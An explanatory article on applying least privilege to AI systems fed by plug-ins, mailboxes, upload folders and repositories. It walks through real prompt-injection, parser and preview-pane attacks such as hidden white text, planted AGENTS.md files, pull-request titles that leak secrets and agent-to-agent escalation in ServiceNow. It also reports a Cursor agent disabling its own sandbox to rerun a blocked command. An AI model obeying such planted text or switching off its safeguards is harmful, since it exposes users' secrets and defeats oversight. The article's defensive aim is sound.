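# Least privilege for plug-ins, file feeds and external data connections in AI-enabled systems

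## The parts of the system and the meaning of least privilege

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each program and each user should hold only the permissions the present task needs. Computer scientists formulated it in the 1970s for machines that many people shared. It has become pressing again because organisations now connect language models to mailboxes, document folders, ticket queues and payment software. Such a system reads text that strangers can write, and often has the authority to send messages, change records or move money. A stranger who gets the right text to the model may be able to use that authority without logging in.

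The processing component of such a system reads incoming material and decides what to do. It is usually a language model plus the software around it. A plug-in is any added component through which the system reads from or acts on another service; vendors also sell these as connectors, apps and agent skills. A file feed is a folder, mailbox, upload form or data stream from which the system automatically takes in files or records. A privilege is permission to perform a specific operation on a specific resource. Permission to read the ledger is separate from permission to write to it, and permission to pay one supplier is separate from permission to pay anyone.

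### An invented example: the accounts assistant

The accounts assistant is an invented system built from ordinary parts. It helps a company's clerks pay suppliers. It reads supplier emails, PDF invoices from an upload folder, an exchange-rate feed and the company's ledger. It can search the ledger, draft an email, send an email, change a supplier's bank details and schedule a payment.

In normal use, a clerk asks the assistant to process the new invoices. It matches each one to an order in the ledger, converts the currency, writes to the supplier if something is missing and schedules the payment. Each of its five operations is needed for some task, including updating a supplier's record when the supplier changes banks.

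### From a supplier's email to a change in the ledger

Suppose a supplier writes that it has moved its account to another bank. The message first crosses from the supplier's mail system into the company's. That crossing is a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parties or components that the owner trusts to different degrees, and where something must check the data. The company's mail server can check which domain sent the message, but not whether the new account number is right.

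A plug-in then fetches the message from the mailbox. In a recent system, the plug-in may well be an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for the custom code that each new data source had required. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other services at launch. By July 2026, the directory of connectors for its Claude assistant listed more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

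Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model; host and model together make up the processing component. The host creates one client for each server, and each server offers data or operations. To get the supplier's email, the host has a client send the mail server a short structured message with an operation's name and arguments. The mail server logs in to the mailbox with a credential the company gave it and returns the text. The server receives only what the host passes to it. The host keeps the full conversation and controls anything that moves between servers.

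The returned text crosses a second trust boundary when it passes from the plug-in to the host. Another firm may have written the plug-in, and the text comes from the supplier in any case. At this point the host can still check the format, the size and the sender's address, because the software stores each in its own field.

Next the host adds the email to the model's input, alongside the clerk's request, the developer's standing instructions and the descriptions of the available operations. This is also a trust boundary, because it puts the supplier's words in the same text as the clerk's. It is easy to overlook because no data leaves the application.

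The model responds with more text, which may include a reply to the clerk and a request for an operation in an agreed format, such as changing a supplier's bank details to a given account number. Writing the request does not change the ledger. The host reads the request and, if it goes ahead, passes it to the ledger plug-in, which logs in with its own credential and makes the change. The last trust boundary before the action is between the model's output and the plug-in, where ordinary program code can still refuse the request.

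Whatever the ledger plug-in returns goes back into the model's input, and the model may then call another operation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent's work as this loop of repeated tool calls. Because of the loop, one email can influence a chain of operations, including some that no one considered when connecting the mailbox.

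MCP standardises this traffic. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and it classes a server's descriptions of its own tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce these rules. Whether the accounts assistant asks for consent before it changes a bank account therefore depends on what the company and its software supplier built into the host and the plug-ins.

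### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model works on tokens, numbered pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, compares the process to a single growing document to which the user, the model and each plug-in call add text.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes how developers usually mark who wrote what. Tags divide the sequence into roles for the developer's instructions, the user's text and the material that tools return. The model is supposed to give the developer's text priority over the user's, and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. However, the tags are in the same stream as everything else, and the model tends to follow them only because of its training. Nothing in its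 architecture prevents it from obeying a command in the tool role.

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection. A visitor types a fragment of the database language SQL into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for the equivalent attack on language models. He hoped for an equivalent fix, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

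David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) and calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A fix for SQL injection can keep a database's commands separate from its data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way.

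Indirect prompt injection is the form of the attack that matters most for plug-ins and file feeds. The model reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The attacker needs only a way to write something the system will later read, not access to the system itself. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, gave the first systematic description and demonstrated working attacks on several systems, including Bing's GPT-4 chat.

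*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models of the time. None had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data, and neither careful prompt wording nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. Those models are long out of date, so the result is better evidence about the design than about any current product. When researchers move an instruction from one role to another, the output often stays the same. A later paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, points out that the model may have misidentified the role, or it may have identified the role correctly but did not follow the ranking of roles.

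Users might not even want a perfect separator. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents are useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they work. A tool's documentation has to change what the model does, because the model learns from it how to use the tool. The accounts assistant has the same difficulty. An invoice that asks the payer to quote a certain reference number contains an instruction from an outsider, and a good assistant will follow it. An invoice that asks for payment into a new account has the same grammatical form. The two requests differ in where the text came from and how much following it would change, and the model's input is a poor basis for judging either.

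### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

If the model cannot be relied on to refuse, the remaining option is to limit what happens when it complies. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of how to do so. It deals with shared computers, and one of its examples is an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list. The reservation agent does not need the list. Even with no reason to suspect him, the airline might withhold it so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

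*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of a longer paper, defines least privilege as the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also gives a practical reason, which is that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it.

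Two more of their eight design principles bear directly on plug-ins. The first, fail-safe defaults, means denying all access except what the rules permit. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company forgets to permit something the accounts assistant needs, a task fails and a clerk complains that day. If the company instead lists what the assistant may not do and forgets an item, nobody notices until someone exploits the gap. Suppose an update gives the mail plug-in a new operation that forwards whole mailboxes. Under fail-safe defaults, the assistant cannot use it until a person grants permission.

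Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. They also held that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The accounts assistant is weakest here, because a change of bank details reaches the ledger under the assistant's own login whether a clerk asked for it or a supplier's email prompted it. If the ledger checks only the login, it will approve both, and the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

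The checks also have to be placed where the details of an action are visible. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that operates a web browser by clicks and keystrokes, where a rule about clicks would be meaningless because a click can do anything. The accounts assistant is easier to control, since "schedule a payment" is a named operation with a supplier, an amount and an account that a rule can refer to. The 2026 version of MCP helps a little by putting the operation's name in a header, so that a gateway in front of the plug-ins can allow or block a call without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot check whose account the money is going to.

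The model itself cannot be the check. If it refuses 99 of every 100 unauthorised requests, the figure Christodorescu and colleagues use, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

The word "necessary" in the 1975 rule is hard to apply to an agent. The developer of a conventional program knows its job in advance. A phone app, for example, does a fixed set of things, so its maker can list the permissions at installation. An agent gets its job from the user's instructions, and the job can change with each new instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a developer asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. Wiping its context and starting again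 would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. The researchers leave it as an open research problem how to adjust the privileges safely when the context already contains text from outsiders.

When a clerk asks the accounts assistant whether the company has paid a particular invoice, the assistant needs only one of its five operations, searching the ledger. If it always has access to all five, it can also redirect a supplier's payments while answering that question. An assistant whose current task is to pay invoices must be able to get them paid, so least privilege cannot remove the risk of giving it that ability.

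### Authentication, filtering and sandboxing

Authentication verifies who is making a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes it from authorisation, which grants access to particular information. A company can authenticate everything in the accounts assistant and still lose money. The email about the new bank account may really come from the supplier's mailbox, which a thief has taken over, and the assistant's login to the ledger is also genuine. Verifying both does not establish that the email should be able to change the supplier's bank details.

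Input filtering is meant to catch hostile text before the model reads it. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A second model can act as the filter, but it reads the same text and has the same weakness. Willison's 2022 article gives an example in which the attack text also included a line aimed at the detector, which then reported nothing wrong. Filters can reduce the number of attacks that get through, and David C recommends some techniques for making injection harder. His main advice is to focus on safeguards outside the model that constrain the system's actions, and to consider whether a language model suits the job at all if the remaining risk is too high. Least privilege is one of those safeguards, and it limits what the system can do when hostile text gets past the filter.

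Sandboxing runs a program in a closed environment, such as a container, that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. This can be a good way to enforce least privilege when the danger is that a plug-in damages the machine it runs on. But much of the harm in systems like the accounts assistant would pass through connections that the sandbox has to leave open. *Agentic AI and Security* notes that a plug-in that reads GitHub issues can still deliver one written by an attacker, even if it runs in a container. Similarly, if the accounts assistant ran in a container that allowed connections only to the mailbox and the payment system, a supplier's email could still cause it to make a payment.

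## Which connections let outsiders write to the system

An entry point is any connection through which someone outside the organisation's control can place content that the system will process. An organisation can find its entry points by checking who can add or change text through each connection without its approval. If any outsider can, the connection is an entry point, even if it is password-protected.

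Administrators are more used to asking who can read a folder or mailbox than who can write to it, and the answers can be very different. For example, only three people in a company might be able to read the mailbox for supplier invoices, but anyone can write to it by sending an email. An administrator who reviewed only read permissions would rate that mailbox among the safest places in the company.

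The question includes "change" because a shared document checked in March may contain new text in April. "Approval" has to mean that a person or a rule accepted this particular content, so a contract with a supplier doesn't count as approval of the wording of every invoice. "Here" should usually mean a single field, since most records combine content from different sources. In a support ticket, for example, the software generates the ticket number and the customer types the description.

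| Connection | Who can write without approval | Text that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Hidden text, attachments, quoted older messages |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | The description of a meeting nobody has accepted |
| Web form | Any visitor | Short fields such as the name |
| Support tickets | Any customer or employee who can open one | Later replies and attachments |
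| Shared drive | Guests and anyone with an editing link | Comments in the margin |
| Upload folder | Anyone with the upload link | File names, text in a PDF that does not show on the page |
| Code repository | On a public project, almost anyone | Titles, comments, instruction files |
| Logs | Anyone who can cause an event | Browser names, usernames from failed logins |
| Partner data feed | The partner and whoever supplies the partner | Notes and description fields |
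| Web page | The site's owner, its advertisers and its commenters | Page metadata and server headers |

A web server's log can contain text written by outsiders, even though the company's own server produces the log. It usually records the address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor controls both. If the company connects a model to the log so that it can explain last night's errors, anyone who can cause an error can put text in the model's input.

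Such text may also reach the model without an employee's request. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attacker may be able to influence the model behind Google's office software without any direct input from the user.

In the accounts assistant, the mailbox and the invoice folder are entry points. The exchange-rate feed is a narrower one. If the software accepts only a number in each field, the provider can send a wrong rate but can't send text. The ledger is a less obvious entry point because only staff can log in to it, but its supplier names and payment references came from invoices.

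### Internal records that outsiders wrote

A database behind a firewall can be full of text that customers typed. The company's access rules cover the staff who edit it by hand, but not the customers who add rows through a web form. Reviewers therefore have to trace each piece of text back to whoever first wrote it, because outsiders' text may reach the AI system through an internal database some time after they submit it.

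A demonstration on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for support tickets and other internal work, shows the damage this can do. ServiceNow's Now Assist product adds AI agents that read and act on the platform's records. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security firm AppOmni, set up two of the standard agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets. The other could read, create and update records across many tables.

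Costello then created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he opened a ticket and used its description to ask any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one. He suggested that the agent find another if it could not do this itself. When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the summarising agent could not copy the contents, so the system passed the work to the record-managing agent, which could. The low-privileged user was then able to read the restricted text in his own ticket.

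The user had never communicated with either agent, so limiting who could talk to them gave no protection. The attack was harmful because Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the conversation, in this case an administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the text they are reading. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and to email records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

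Three default settings let the agents find each other: the standard models supported discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined one team, and each newly published agent was visible to the rest. ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. He did not really disagree, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that "this isn't a bug in the AI". Because each part did what its settings allowed, customers who wait for a patch may never get one. The attack requires tools that run without a person confirming each step. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this problem, and its account of the attack gives no success rate.

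### Signed feeds, colleagues' documents and stored memory

A partner's data feed often comes with a digital signature, a value computed from the file and a secret key. By checking the signature, the recipient learns that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the content got into the file. For example, an online marketplace may sign a daily list of products even though thousands of sellers wrote the descriptions. The recipient needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who could have influenced it, and a signature supplies only the last entry in that record.

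Documents from colleagues have the same gap, even when no cryptography is involved. Suppose a buyer pastes three paragraphs from a supplier's email into a briefing note and saves it to the shared drive. The drive lists the buyer as the author, so a system that trusts employees' documents will trust the supplier's paragraphs too, even though the buyer followed the rules and the drive worked normally. The same thing happens with forwarded emails.

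Memory can let outside text affect an assistant days or weeks after it arrives. Many assistants save facts from one conversation and add them to the model's input in later ones. For example, the accounts assistant might process an email on Monday claiming that a supplier has confirmed its new bank account by phone, and save that as a fact about the supplier. If a clerk asks it to pay the supplier on Thursday, nothing in the request comes from outside and the email may no longer be in the conversation, but the model's input includes the email's claim as a remembered fact.

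Businesses already try to write to assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI services that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting preference. The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Outsiders can therefore write to the system through the same box the user types in.

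Microsoft counted different prompts, not clicks or altered memories, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. All the prompts came from real businesses, not criminal groups. However, ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available, and a thief could use the same kind of link.

### A text file in the Downloads folder

A website can save a file to the Downloads folder on an employee's computer without the user clicking or giving permission. This makes it an upload folder in practice, though few people would list it as one. In October 2026, the company Forever Security described a case on a customer's machine, reported in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

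The file was named AGENTS.md, the name developers use for a plain text file of instructions to coding agents, the AI tools that write and run code. Someone had written it to look like ordinary engineering guidelines and to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

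Operating systems ask the user before they run a downloaded program, but they give no such warning for a text file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, even though strangers can leave files in it. According to Forever's data, about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder.

The attack described above was used in practice, but the success rates come from tests Forever ran afterwards. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malicious package. The agent's permission to edit its own settings made this worse, because the change applied to the whole computer and every later session ran the attacker's command, whatever the project.

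The researchers used a different attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They wrote an instruction file meant to redirect the agent's traffic, including the token that keeps the user logged in, to a server they controlled. Claude Code followed the instructions about 50% of the time, and a captured token was enough to take over the account. The two percentages don't fairly compare the products because the attacks differed, although the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool. Help Net Security does not report the number of attempts behind either figure.

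Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That seems generous to the vendors, since a coding agent could at least refuse to treat Downloads as a project folder.

### Pull requests that set off an agent

Public code repositories accept submissions from strangers. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, outsiders can usually open an issue (a report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The GitHub Actions service can run a project's scripts automatically when someone opens either one. Some projects now use it to start an AI agent that sorts the issue or reviews the change.

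In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three of these agents. He had developed the attack with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the targets as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces Guan's report, which gives the details.

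Anthropic's tool copied the title of each pull request straight into the model's prompt. The agent could run commands on the machine and had inherited the project's secrets, including the model's API key and a repository token. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent posted the secrets as a comment on the pull request. He attacked Google's tool through the text of an issue and its comments, and the API key again appeared in public. In most attacks through email or web pages, someone has to ask the assistant to look at the content, but here opening the pull request or issue was enough to start the agent.

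Copilot was harder to attack. A maintainer had to assign the issue to it, so Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. GitHub had also added three safeguards outside the model. It removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a key, and blocked most network addresses. Guan got past all three. The agent could still find the secrets by inspecting other programs on the machine, and it could send them out by submitting code to GitHub, the one route it needed for its work.

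Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and blocked the command Guan had used. Guan replied that a different command does the same thing. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue and later described the exposure as an architectural limitation. The three companies paid him less than $2,000 in total.

These were demonstrations, and whether they work depends on how a project is set up. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the repository. Guan reports that some projects override this default but does not say how many.

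Criminals plant files in code projects. Google Cloud describes a project, labelled as a coding challenge, with a settings file that makes the developer's machine download and run outside code when someone opens the folder. Google's analysts linked it to a hacking group they already tracked. The code editor processes the file, so the attack works without fooling a model. Agents that hunt for security flaws are also exposed because they often have to read code that nobody has vetted. The AI Now Institute has demonstrated an exploit against Claude Code and Codex when they are used for this work.

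### How often hostile instructions turn up

The largest count so far is for web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages were about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million.

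The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that a site hosted for others, such as job postings, and under 2% were in comments and other user contributions. A company therefore gains little by limiting its assistant to pages without a comment section. Over half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page and browsers do not display.

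Few of these operators seem to be after anyone's data. Khodayari and colleagues sorted a larger set of 15,387 injections, including some found through two services that scan the internet for connected machines. More than half were meant to make the model produce garbage. Thousands more were meant to stop the reuse of content or reveal which visitors were bots. Only 13 were requests for secrets or other confidential information. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials. That highest rate was for smaller models reading plain text.

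Google searched the same archive for a list of phrases, used a model to classify the matches and had people do a final review. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of pages, so the growth may be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

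A search for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently, and a study of job applications suggests how many it might miss. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Software looked for text that a machine would extract but a person could not see, such as white letters on a white page. A language model then judged whether the text had been hidden deliberately. This process flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

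More than 90% of those contained no instruction. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills, invented experience or text copied from the job advertisement, all of which is false or misleading data. About 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Applicants were already hiding keywords from human readers in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the longer of their two datasets, however, the half-yearly rate was 0.6% to 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was down to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate also fell in the other dataset, but the estimated number of CVs with hidden text kept rising because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues treat their totals as a minimum. They did not test whether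 the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

For email, there are reports from security vendors but no comparable rate. Scholten and Filar (2026) of Sublime Security write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections the company sees in real email are meant to make AI security tools classify a message as harmless. They show one in a fake health insurance announcement, with hidden text below the visible message. The hidden text targets the filter, and the theft still depends on a person clicking a link.

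Hidden text can also take over an assistant that summarises email. Gibney demonstrated this in a laboratory, on a system without safeguards, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Steve Wilson, quoted by the software security firm ReversingLabs, sees signs that attackers are experimenting with the technique and that underground sellers offer tools for it, but no evidence yet that it is a routine, large-scale email attack.

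## What hostile input does: break the parser, instruct the model or supply false data

A hostile payload is content that someone places in an entry point to make the system do something its owner does not want. It may exploit a bug in the program that opens the file, give the model instructions, or state a false fact that the program and the model both process correctly. Most of the hostile text that researchers have counted so far is addressed to a language model, but an outsider's file can also do harm without instructing one. A single PDF invoice could contain all three kinds of attack, with a malformed form to exploit the bug, a line of white text to instruct the model, and a thief's account number as the false fact.

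The restrictions that help against these payloads hardly overlap. Isolating the program that opens the invoice limits the damage from the malformed form, but the false account number has to be caught another way, such as by phoning the supplier.

### Flaws in the software that opens the file

Before a model can read an invoice, a program called a parser has to turn the file into text or other data that the rest of the system can use. Parsers have bugs like any other software, and a format such as PDF is hard to parse correctly because it allows forms, scripts and embedded files. If an attacker exploits one of those bugs, the model's resistance to hostile instructions doesn't help, since the attack may be over before the model receives any text.

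Apache Tika is an open-source toolkit that extracts text from files in many formats. Developers have built it into search indexing systems in particular, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025). Allison (2025) announced a critical flaw in Tika in *CVE-2025-66516*. A PDF can include an XFA form, which uses XML, a general language for structured data. An XML document can define entities, short names that the parser replaces with longer content. The parser fetches an external entity's content from a file or a network address. Tika did not restrict external entities properly, so a crafted PDF could make it fetch a file on the server or material from an address inside the company's network.

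Depending on the system around it, the parser may include the fetched material in the extracted text, which an AI system then passes to its model and perhaps stores in a search index. The parser may also send the material to an outside address while following another reference. In both cases, the harm comes from the parser's access to other files and to the network, neither of which it needs to extract text from a PDF.

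OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) scores the flaw at 9.8 out of 10, and ThaiCERT scores it at 10.0. OSV rates the attack as working over a network without a login or any user action. In the accounts assistant, uploading the PDF to the invoice folder would therefore be enough to carry out the attack.

An earlier notice, CVE-2025-54988, named Tika's PDF module, where the hostile file enters. As Allison explains, the faulty code was in Tika's core, so anyone who updated the PDF module but not the core was still vulnerable. The earlier notice also failed to mention that older versions keep the PDF parser in a different package. NIST's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, classes it as improper restriction of XML external entity references, a weakness that is not specific to AI.

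Data files can be dangerous for a related reason. Serialisation turns a program's objects into a file or message, and deserialisation rebuilds them. Some formats are so flexible that rebuilding an object can run code that came with it. Python's pickle format, long used to save machine learning models, is the best-known example. Loading a hostile pickle file can run whatever code its author put in it, so a downloaded model deserves the same suspicion as a downloaded program. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only a model's numbers and a description of their layout.

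Messages between plug-ins have the same weakness if the receiving software doesn't check them properly. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) criticises MCP for leaving strict validation of structured objects to implementers. Its example is MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers during development. The tool accepted unverified input, so attackers could run code on the machine remotely by sending crafted messages. The developers fixed this in version 0.14.1.

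### SneakPeek and other preview flaws

A preview pane also parses the file it displays, though users tend to think of it as a picture of the file. Researchers at the security firm Noma Labs found a flaw they named SneakPeek in Claude Code Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application for its coding agent. Ahmed (2026) covered it in *Claude Code Desktop Flaw Let Malicious HTML Steal Developer Credentials* on 16 October, two months after the final fix.

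Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes an attack that uses a coverage report, an HTML page showing how much of the code the tests run. The attacker hides JavaScript in the report and publishes it in an ordinary-looking code repository. When a developer downloads the repository and asks Claude Code to review or edit the report, the application displays it in the preview pane. The script then runs, reads files on the developer's computer and sends them to the attacker's server, all without a new permission prompt.

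Three defences should have stopped the attack. One blocked scripts, another isolated the displayed page, and the third filtered the files and addresses that the page could request. They worked for small files. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains that the application saved HTML files over 256 KB to a temporary file and opened that instead, so the attacker only had to make the report larger than that limit. The script then ran, and the filter on local files was inactive.

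The script could reach the keys and tokens that developers keep on their machines, including those for Amazon's cloud, GitHub, npm and Claude, though an HTML report needs none of them. Noma reported the flaw on 4 July 2026. Anthropic rated it 8.7 out of 10 and released a fix on 24 July. The researchers got around that fix with a web worker, a background script that a page can start. Anthropic released the final fix on 17 August, in version 1.30096.1.

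Forever Security, the company behind the Downloads folder tests, found similar holes in Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's code editor VS Code. In all three, a single local file could read the rest of the disk, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Claude Desktop and VS Code limited a page to its project folder but did not apply the limit to the page's web workers. Codex had no folder check. Neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix by 29 October.

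Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had already answered a prompt asking whether to trust the project folder, though Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that a coding assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

A loader can leak files even if it displays nothing. Tego AI (2026), a security company, described a repository whose instruction file imports a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file elsewhere on the disk. Claude Code followed the link out of the project and included the other file's contents in its first request to the model, because its safety check examined the link's name instead of its destination. Anthropic had already fixed this mistake twice in another part of the program, but it closed Tego's report on the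 grounds that the developer had trusted the folder. This leak is less serious than SneakPeek because the contents go by default to the model's provider, not to the attacker. It becomes serious if the repository also contains a settings file that redirects the tool's traffic.

The vendors have a point, because a developer who runs a stranger's project has given it a good deal of access anyway. But they ask the question before the developer has seen what the project does, and answering yes allows far more than displaying a report.

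### Isolating the parser

These attacks would gain little if the parser had access to nothing worth stealing and could not send data out. For the accounts assistant, the company could start a small program in a fresh container for each PDF invoice in the upload folder. The program could read only that invoice and write one result, with no network access and no login to the ledger or mailbox. The system would delete the container when the program finished or exceeded a time or memory limit.

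In that environment, a PDF that exploits the Tika flaw can make the parser request a network address, but the request fails, and the parser can read only the local files in the container. An attacker who runs code there controls a nearly empty machine that will soon be deleted. The isolation may have flaws, because containers share the operating system of the computer they run on. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it provides stronger isolation but is somewhat slower.

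The next step is to convert the document to something simple, such as plain text or a picture of each page, which removes scripts, forms and external references. The conversion has to take place inside the container because the converter must open the original file. However, a converted spreadsheet loses its formulas, and a developer building a web page needs to see its scripts run. It is better to run those scripts in a disposable environment that does not contain the developer's keys. Cybersecurity360 also recommends keeping fewer credentials on the workstation.

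Outside the container, ordinary code can then check the result against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type and limits of each. For an invoice, the fields might be an order number, a date, a currency code, an amount and an account number. The code rejects anything that does not fit the schema. If the invoice is free-form, a model with no other privileges can extract the fields.

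Checking a file's format also prevents more ordinary problems. @IT's *「Claude Cowork」にファイル流出の脆弱性 巧妙な間接的プロンプトインジェクションの具体的な中身* (2026) reports a finding by the security company PromptArmor that when Claude tried to read a file whose contents did not match its extension, the Claude API returned errors for the rest of the conversation. An attacker could use this to disable an assistant. A program that compares the extension with the contents can catch the mismatch before the file reaches the model.

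### Text that a person cannot see

An isolated parser that works correctly will still pass on a sentence telling the model to email the ledger to a stranger. The text is harmless to the parser but dangerous once the model reads it, because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

A person who reviews the document first may never see that sentence, because formatting can hide text from a reader, while the model often receives only the characters. PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer, two days after Anthropic released a preview of it in January 2026. As @IT describes the demonstration, the user connects a folder of confidential files and uploads a Word document that is supposed to teach the agent a skill. The document contains instructions in one-point white type on a white background, with the lines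 squeezed together. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork uploads the confidential files to the attacker's account without needing anyone's approval.

Besides white text, attackers can use a link to give a model instructions. In July 2026 the security company Oasis published a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop that took one click on a crafted link to exploit (Luz, 2026, *PromptFiction*). The link opened the application and gave the agent a prompt, which the agent acted on without waiting for the user to press send. According to Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code*, the researchers pushed the hostile part of the prompt off the screen and left a harmless request in view. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

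In Forever's attack on the coding tool Cursor, a web page showed the developer a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked permission to run it, which the developer could give by pressing Enter. The developer approved it because of the button's label. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. A sandbox that the agent can switch off is a poor limit. Help Net Security notes that the attack does not always work, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

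Software can remove much of the hidden text. It can delete characters that are tiny, off the page or the same colour as the background, or it can turn each page into a picture and extract the text from that. The second method brings what the model reads closer to what the reviewer sees. An attacker then has to put instructions where somebody might notice them.

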